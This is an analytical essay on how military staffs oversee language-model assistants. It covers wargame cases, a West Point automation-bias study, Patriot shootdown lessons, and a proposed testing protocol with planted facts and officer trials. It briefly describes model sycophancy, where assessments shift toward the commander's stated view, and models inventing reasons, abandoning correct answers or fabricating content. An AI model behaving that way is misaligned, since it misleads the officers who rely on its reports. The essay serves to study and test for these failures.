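Instructors at the US Army War College have seen officers defend a machine's bad plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on July 18, 2025, in a course for officers who serve on theater army staffs. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged its use at first, but the team turned to it as soon as the organizers allowed it.

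Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players realized thirty minutes into the game. One of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Unlike the pilots in the flight-planning study, this player kept deferring to the machine after the flaw was known. The team was slow to change course and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, nearly lost the game as a result.

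The other exercise, on July 1, asked Army strategists to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the model raised Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about possibilities outside their data, but the exercise can't support so broad a claim. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, the strategists overlooked it too, and the lead facilitator had noticed other students doing the same since the subject faded from the news. The exercise does show that a staff can't count on an assistant to raise an issue that everyone else has overlooked.

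The students' final proposal was also much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they didn't simply adopt it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no scores and no comparison with unaided teams, so the games show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested a much simpler aid on many more people. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw an identification attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized which adviser was named, whether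 the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested.

The adviser described in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) only labeled aircraft, although the article calls it a "chatbot". It gave no reasons and nobody could question it, so it was more like the icon on a Patriot screen than a staff assistant.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

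The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count every case in which someone kept their first answer. About half of the cadets' 516 cases should have involved correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly 90% of it. More probably, many had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

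The comparison can't show that military training made the difference, although Defense One's headline implies that it did. The cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before them. Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

In the randomized part of the study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, which it would be if such descriptions were reliable. But in the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a description that was unrelated to the advice's accuracy.

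### Which failures has nobody counted?

Most other military experience with language models comes from classrooms. War on the Rocks published lessons from the Marine Command and Staff College, where a few students used a language model in four of five planning exercises in 2024–25. A 2026 Small Wars Journal article credits AI with speeding up work and improving novice planners' use of doctrine in a November 2025 wargame at the Army's staff college. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how faculty there used language models to play the higher headquarters in an exercise. These are instructors' and participants' accounts, not controlled trials. Even Scale AI, which sells Donovan, writes of "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence".

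None of the trials counted the important facts that a model's summaries left out. Nitzl and colleagues scored the soldiers' answers, not the summaries the soldiers had read. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test omission errors, because participants never had the chance to respond to an aid that gave no output. The CAE experiment provided examples of fabrications but didn't report how often they occurred.

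No trial compared the same recommendation with and without a written rationale, which would show whether the rationale makes officers accept more bad plans. The invented armed units suggest sycophancy, but no trial varied the commander's stated view to see whether the advice changed with it. Nobody measured how often rewording or repeating a request changed the plan, or whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

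These trials also didn't test hidden use of AI, as in the case of the Chinese ship, because the users knew when they were working with AI. The nearest evidence is the West Point advice that supposedly came from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the analyst as for the AI, which suggests that hiding the machine's role would have made little difference to them. But the cadets were looking at the aircraft themselves, whereas readers of an intelligence report usually have only the report.

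## Which lessons of supervisory control still hold?

Most of the lessons still hold, but several of the old remedies no longer work, because a staff officer is more likely to believe a language model's well-written mistake than to stop monitoring the model. Military trials have measured few of these mistakes, so a headquarters has to take much of its guidance from the experience of control rooms and missile crews.

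### People monitor reliable systems poorly

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are bad at supervising automated industrial plants. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

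Patriot crews also struggled to stay alert. Hawley recalls in his CNAS report that after the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Boredom is probably less of a problem for an officer reading a draft than for an operator at a radar console, because the officer asked for the text and reading it is active work. Distraction is at least as much of a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operations center fits this description well, since the officer also has a phone to answer and a map to update, and the draft already looks finished.

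Serious errors may also be too rare to keep an officer alert. If he reads 20 drafts a day and one in 200 contains a serious error, he will meet one about every ten days. If he notices only three in ten, he will notice one about every 33 days, and errors will seem less than a third as common as they are. He may never learn that a summary left something out, whereas a plant operator usually finds out when the process goes wrong.

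Bainbridge also identified a harder problem. If a plant uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A staff officer with a short draft and its sources can check more, but under pressure he is likely to judge only whether the draft looks acceptable. A language model's draft usually will, since the model's training rewarded answers that people liked. A box marked "reviewed" would work no better than the plant operator's log. It would be more useful to have the officer write down which line of which report supports the claim the decision depends on, because that is hard to do without opening the report.

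### A veto needs time and independent information

Patriot crews could stop an engagement, but in automatic mode they had few other ways to influence it. The rules required "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even when control meant little more than having somebody at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

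Before the second of the 2003 shootdowns, commanders had tried to strengthen the veto by keeping launchers on standby, so that there would be a second look before any launch. Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. They were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit an American F-18. The standby rule gave the crew more time but no information from outside the system, and it meant that an order to ready the launchers was enough to cause a launch.

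Requiring a person's consent before firing was not enough to prevent errors either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), reports that in some of that year's incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified track.

This lesson applies to staffs almost unchanged. A staff usually has more time than a missile crew, but it may have less independent information. If the assistant summarized the reports, wrote the assessment and drafted the order, a commander who compares the three will find that they agree. The commander of the invented brigade could study all three for an hour without learning about the trucks with bridging equipment.

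Whoever approves a plan therefore needs at least one source of information that did not pass through the assistant, such as a call to the patrol leader. They also need to know exactly what their approval will trigger. If an agent automatically sends every order moved to a folder called "ready", an officer could easily repeat the tactical director's mistake.

### Operators need the raw data

Bainbridge supported a proposal to wire a plant's main readings directly to the operator's panel, so that the operator would have them in an emergency if the computer's displays were unavailable. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control.

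A language model's errors are rarely obvious, because a false sentence looks much like a true one. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) explains that people normally judge information partly by its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it, and that a chatbot's fluent answer hides those cues. A staff officer therefore needs the raw data even more than a radar operator does, but takes far longer to read it. A Patriot operator can read a track's height and speed in seconds. A staff officer who spent a minute on each of the brigade's 400 overnight items would need six hours and 40 minutes.

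A less time-consuming approach is to keep the cues next to each claim. Ordinary software could copy the time of the report and the grade of its source into separate fields, where the model can't reword them. The officer could then see which few originals he needs to open.

### Users must know an aid's limits before they rely on it

According to Hawley, crews should build trust through experience and learn when the system deserves it. This is feasible when a system has a fairly small set of recurring faults. In 2003, Patriot classified the British jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and interference produced the false ballistic missile. The Army has since added such incidents to its training and taught crews to query the system about its classifications. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes occurred in tests of newer software, particularly when events departed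 from the script.

A staff also needs to know its assistant's limits, but it can't learn them the same way. A model's errors vary with subject and wording, so an officer who sees the assistant put a convoy in the wrong place learns little about when it will misread a ship's manifest. Endsley points out that users have to learn from experience what an AI system can do. They often get it wrong, and their mistaken ideas are hard to correct. The supplier may also change the model before users have learned its limits.

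Suppliers may not know their models' limits in military work either. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Company officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certifying military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. That argument concerns autonomous weapons. A language model that assists a staff changes too often for a single certificate, so CSET's proposal to train and qualify users and to recertify units regularly suits it better. The certificate should list the tasks it covers, since nobody can list every error the model might make. For example, it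 could cover one version of the model for three months, for summarizing supply reports but not for calculating march times.

### Skills fade when people don't use them

Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who only monitors a plant may lose the skills he needs to take over when a fault occurs. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Military staffs may now be in the same position. A lieutenant who has only edited a model's drafts has had less chance to learn to notice when a summary is missing something than an officer who wrote his own briefings for ten years.

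There is still little evidence that relying on AI erodes a staff's skills. Endsley wrote in 2023 that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects such skills. Defense One mentions newer research suggesting that people lose abilities they hand over to AI, but cites no measurements from a command staff. Some skills can also fade without much harm, as long division has. A staff mainly needs to keep the skills required to catch the assistant's errors or work without it.

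An officer can understand the current situation less well even if he keeps his skills. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer gets that feel when he writes a summary himself, because he reads all the reports, including the ones he leaves out, but he doesn't get it from a finished summary.

One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, a staff could write one briefing in ten without the assistant, which would give up a tenth of the time saved. Bainbridge also thought the operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

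### Organizations set the default of trust

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, a Navy system that, like Patriot, can launch missiles unless a person stops it. According to Hawley, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot. The Army became more confident after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Training relied on rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system without question. The Navy preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors identify a track. A 1991 manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

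Aegis worked correctly aboard the Vincennes in 1988, but the crew misread or overlooked what it showed, so preferring human judgment doesn't guarantee safety. A comparison of two weapons with a handful of accidents can't establish which default is safer, especially since ships and land batteries work in different conditions. But it is good evidence that doctrine and training affect how much crews trust a machine.

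The same is probably true of a headquarters. A commander sets a default when he praises a section for its speed, or when he asks at every briefing who read the original reports. A former senior military official told Defense One that the demand for new targets grows as a conflict goes on, so careful habits formed in peacetime may not last. But a general order to distrust the assistant would also do harm, just as the Kenyan clinicians did harm by ignoring valid alerts. The default should depend on the task. An officer could accept a reformatted fuel request unless something looks odd, but treat a judgment about enemy intent as unverified until someone has read the reports behind it.

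### Can an officer question the assistant?

Endsley argues that AI brings back the old problems of automation and adds new ones. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable and extensive automation becomes, the less likely people are to be ready when they need to take over. She thinks AI makes this worse because it is harder to understand and can change over time. People also anchor on the AI's recommendation before they look for other information, and they can't easily tell when they have lost track of the situation. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness had little relation to objective measures.

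Part of her account is out of date. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information it already had and predict likely words, which poorly describes later models that have settled open mathematical conjectures. But better models don't refute the conundrum, because it predicts more trouble as reliability rises.

The opposing view is that an officer can question a conversational aid more freely than a track classifier. He can ask which reports support the northern road, or what the enemy would be doing if the assessment were wrong, and get a relevant answer in seconds. Patriot crews now learn to query their system too, but a console can return only the data it holds on a track, whereas a language model can respond to an objection that no designer foresaw.

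Being able to question the assistant is a real advantage, but its answer comes from the same process that may have produced the mistake, whereas an air-defense console's data come from sensors. The model may invent another reason, or abandon a correct answer because the officer sounds doubtful. Questions are most useful when the reply leads to something outside the model. "Which patrol saw the bridge, and when?" is therefore a better question than "Are you sure?" because it sends the officer to a log he can open.

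People also have to ask questions, but participants in the CAE experiment asked roughly one real question per run. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up. Endsley wants AI systems to explain their recommendations and show their sources and reliability, though she accepts that people who must act in real time often can't study an explanation. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports her case for showing sources more than her case for explanations.

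### What do the general remedies cost?

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw the advice at once. Each of the others either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

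Overall, these three designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and reasons immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People rated the most effective designs worst. The benefit was also greater for people who like demanding mental work, so a tired night shift might gain less. Choosing ingredients is very different from planning an operation, but the task did separate the effect of the delay or first decision from the effect of the advice itself.

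A forced 30-second pause in the Pentagon's spot-report tool would use up less than 3% of the time the tool reportedly saves. Forty requests in a shift would add 20 minutes of waiting. But an officer can read email during the pause instead of checking the output, and the Patriot crews' second look did not prevent the next shootdown.

Judging first takes much longer, because the officer does the work he hoped to save. If an unaided assessment takes 20 minutes and a review of the assistant's version takes five, he needs 25 minutes in all. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors also did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the model went first. Judging first therefore makes most sense when a mistake would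 be serious and the assistant isn't clearly better than the officer. In other cases, he could spend two minutes writing down a provisional answer and what would change his mind, though this may protect him less.

Another option is to make users explain why the advice might be wrong before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that this works, but none of their three designs required such an explanation. The same paper warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance. Even two minutes per explanation would add 80 minutes to a shift with 40 requests.

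A separate checker can be another model or another person. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors did better with warnings based partly on other models' ratings, and the warnings took almost no extra time. A second officer doubles the time spent on review and may add little. Suppose a batch of drafts contains ten errors, and an officer can find only five of them by checking the reports that the assistant received. An officer who catches 60% of those five finds three. A second officer with the same skill, who checks the same reports independently, finds 1.2 more on average. Neither has a good chance of finding the other five without looking at reports that the assistant didn't receive.

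A checker outside the unit can also be too slow, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The units launched no more missiles in that war, and Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

Practice with planted errors has the weakest support. The trials with doctors used planted errors to measure people's responses, and no published trial appears to have tested whether practice with them helps a staff. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If an assistant is wrong in 5% of drafts and trainers corrupt 20% of the correct ones, 24% of drafts will contain errors, and officers may come to trust the assistant too little.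 A planted error could also end up in a real report.

Trainers can reduce both risks by using old reports in a separate session and telling the officers the assistant's usual error rate. A monthly one-hour session would take a total of six working hours from a section of six officers. The errors should vary in subject and form, because officers who practice only on invented place names may learn to check little besides place names.

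## How should an assistant be tested before a staff relies on it?

A staff should first test the assistant alone on reports whose contents the testers already know, and then compare how officers perform with and without it. Both tests are necessary because a model that rarely makes mistakes can still do harm if officers never catch them.

### Decide what counts as failure

The hypothetical brigade wants its assistant to read the last 24 hours of reporting, write an eight-sentence summary and recommend a course of action. Before anyone runs the model, the commander should write down what harm each kind of error would do and how often he would tolerate that error. If he waits for the scores, he will be tempted to set limits that the assistant passes. The limits below are illustrative.

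| Error | Likely harm | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false enemy position | The brigade sends troops to the wrong place | 1% of summaries |
| A missing report that would change the plan | Nobody watches the river | 1% of such reports |
| An assessment that follows the commander's view | He mistakes it for independent support | 5% of assessments |
| A wrong time for a routine patrol | An officer loses a few minutes | 10% of summaries |

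An assistant may well fail the strictest of these limits, since even the best model in the Vectara figures added unsupported content to about 3% of its summaries. If it fails, the brigade could use the assistant only for supply reports or have an officer check every enemy position. Either would be better than relaxing the limit.

### The model on its own

Testers need packets of reports with known contents, which they can build from old exercises. Each packet comes with a list of its facts and contains one planted fact that must appear in the summary. In one packet, the planted fact could be the presence of trucks with bridging equipment, which a patrol log identifies only by type number. In another, it could be a sighting that contradicts every other report, or one marked "possibly true", a caveat the summary must also include. If a planted fact is missing, testers can check the search results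 to see whether the search software or the model dropped it. To find fabrications, they compare each claim in the summary with the packet.

Some packets should contain nothing alarming, so that an assistant can't pass by treating everything as urgent. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) also recommends questions whose correct answer is "no" or "I don't know", and document collections that include obsolete or false material.

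Suppose the assistant keeps the planted fact in all 300 of 300 independent packets. The 95% upper bound on its error rate p is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A single error raises the bound to about 1.6%, so a brigade with a 1% limit would have to fail the assistant. Even an assistant that loses only 0.2% of planted facts would have just a 55% chance of passing. With 1,000 packets, the testers could allow four errors and still keep the bound below 1%, and the same assistant would pass about 95% of the time.

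The packets have to be independent for this to work. If the testers plant ten facts in each of 30 packets, one bad search can lose several at once. With m facts per packet and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of facts has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

At a correlation of 0.2, 300 facts provide about as much information as 107 independent ones, and a run with no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2.8%. Running one packet 300 times would be even less informative, because it would measure the error rate for that packet alone.

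For each packet, the testers should pick a request at random from a set that several officers wrote in their own words, typos included. They should also test 30 of the packets in five wordings, running each wording three times, to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. O'Brien points out that variation may be harmless as long as the answers don't switch between acceptable and unacceptable.

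The testers measure sycophancy by submitting 100 packets twice, once with a remark that the commander thinks the enemy is withdrawing and once with a remark that he expects an attack. The reports are identical, so the assessment should be too. Suppose it shifts toward his stated view in 24 packets and away from it in six. Random variation should produce equal numbers of shifts in each direction, so the commander's view has changed the assessments by a net 18 percentage points, far above the 5% limit. The testers can also reply "Are you sure?" to correct answers and count how many the model changes.

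### Officers with and without the assistant

A model's good test score doesn't guarantee better staff work. In a report on military testing, CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

For the trial, the testers randomly assign officers to work with or without the assistant on the same packets, all under the deadline and interruptions of a real night shift. The testers plant errors in some of the assistant's drafts, preferably errors the model made in the earlier test, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The officers know that the assistant can be wrong, but not how often or where. In the trials with doctors, half the cases contained errors, which could make people unusually wary, so planting errors in two of every ten drafts is a reasonable compromise.

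The judges should not know who had the assistant. They should check each plan for specific decisions, such as guarding the river, because a wrong plan can make a good general impression if it is well written.

The testers must score the cases with right advice separately from those with wrong advice. Suppose officers without the assistant decide correctly on 85% of the packets chosen for seeded errors, and the testers want to detect a fall to 70% among officers who receive the flawed drafts. The number of independent decisions they need in each group is

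(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one.

Decisions by the same officer are correlated, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. If each officer makes two such decisions, with a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs about 142 decisions from 71 officers in each group. Giving each officer more cases reduces the number of officers needed, but at that correlation each group still needs at least 24.

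The trial can be smaller if every officer works both with and without the assistant, on different packets and in random order. Differences in general skill then cancel out, and about 47 officers in total are enough if each makes two decisions on seeded-error packets with the assistant and two without it. More will be needed if some officers are much more easily misled than others. Officers who catch an error early may also be more careful for the rest of the day. Even 47 is more than a brigade can spare, so a staff college or a service's test agency should run the trial for many units.

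A benefit can be harder to detect than the harm. If right advice raises correct decisions from 85% to 90%, testers need about 680 independent decisions per group to be as likely to detect the benefit as the harm.

The results of both tests together show whether the assistant is worth having. With a gain of five points when the advice is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, the assistant breaks even at an error rate e where

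5 × (1 − e) = 15 × e

That gives a break-even point of 25%. If each mistake the assistant causes does five times as much harm as each one it prevents, the break-even point falls to about 6%. The gain and the loss come from the officers' trial, and e comes from the test of the model.

### What does the Pentagon require?

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), exempts generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it "mature", and no revision that ends the exemption appears to be public. For other kinds of AI, the manual requires much of the testing that a staff assistant needs. Testers must withhold an independent set of test data from the developers, evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior, and support the evaluation of changes caused by model updates. Test plans must also allow for hallucinations, a problem best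 known in the generative models that the manual exempts.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense law, imposes a broader duty with later deadlines. The Pentagon must complete an assessment framework with testing procedures by June 1, 2027, and assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military or office work, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but an agent one brigade built for itself probably doesn't. The law leaves the design of the tests to the Pentagon, so it doesn't require seeded errors or a trial with officers. According to Lawfare, another section requires the intelligence community to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI.

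The difference between a law and an internal rule matters because of the January AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. The strategy orders officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. That board could waive testing rules that exist only as department policy, though not section 1533.

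Much of the remaining material is advice. According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is therefore advisory. The recommendation by CDAO (2024), the Pentagon's chief AI office, to embed test teams in generative AI pilots is also advisory. CDAO also published a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI, described in its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It is unclear how much authority the toolkit still has, because the January strategy ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with that strategy.

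Some binding rules apply to language models, but they govern users and suppliers. Marines must independently verify generative AI output before using it in official products, according to *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026). Under contract guidance from October 2026, buyers are to demand "truth-seeking" models, and suppliers have 15 business days to answer a notice about a bad output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A staff will have acted on a false report long before then. The White House memo behind this guidance also exempts national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes.

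The Pentagon may also lack the people to do more. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found only three of the ten authorized posts in the office for responsible AI filled in February.

### Is such testing too slow?

One objection to long trials is that they may outlast the models they test, because suppliers replace their models every few months. The January strategy also argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Delay can do harm if a new model makes fewer mistakes than the one officers are still using.

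But the test has to be repeated after an update, because nobody knows whether the old results apply to the new model. An error-free run on 300 packets sets no upper limit on the new model's error rate, and officers who have learned where the old model goes wrong may check the wrong things. Changes to the search software or standing instructions can have the same effect. O'Brien recommends holding the system fixed during a test and repeating the test when the system changes. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* adds that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody knows where it fails.

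The staff can solve this by running a short check after every update and the full trial less often. The short check uses the 300 packets with planted facts and the 100 pairs with opposite commander views, which makes 500 summaries. The model finishes in under two hours if each summary takes two minutes and ten run at once. Software can search for most of the planted facts and compare the paired assessments. People still have to look for fabrications, which takes ten hours if they spend ten minutes on each of 60 summaries. The staff could have a result within two days and, if its contract allows, keep using the old version until then.

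This check will catch a large deterioration but may miss a small one. If an update raises the rate of lost facts from 0.2% to 0.5%, the new model still has a 22% chance of a clean run. The testers should also keep the packets secret and replace some each time, so that developers can't train a model on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a federal platform that grades models on exclusive data, and section 1533 provides for the Pentagon to use other agencies' assessments. Such assessments could supplement the short check but not replace it, because they don't test the brigade's own search software and reports.

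The short check also can't show whether officers read the new model's drafts less carefully. The full trial should therefore take place about once a year, and sooner if the assistant gets a new task or tool, or if officers start accepting many more drafts unchanged. At 25 minutes a case, ten cases with the assistant and ten without would take each officer a little over eight hours. Preparing the packets takes far longer, but much of that work can be reused.

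The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A two-day check for false statements and missing facts could run during those months without delaying the release.
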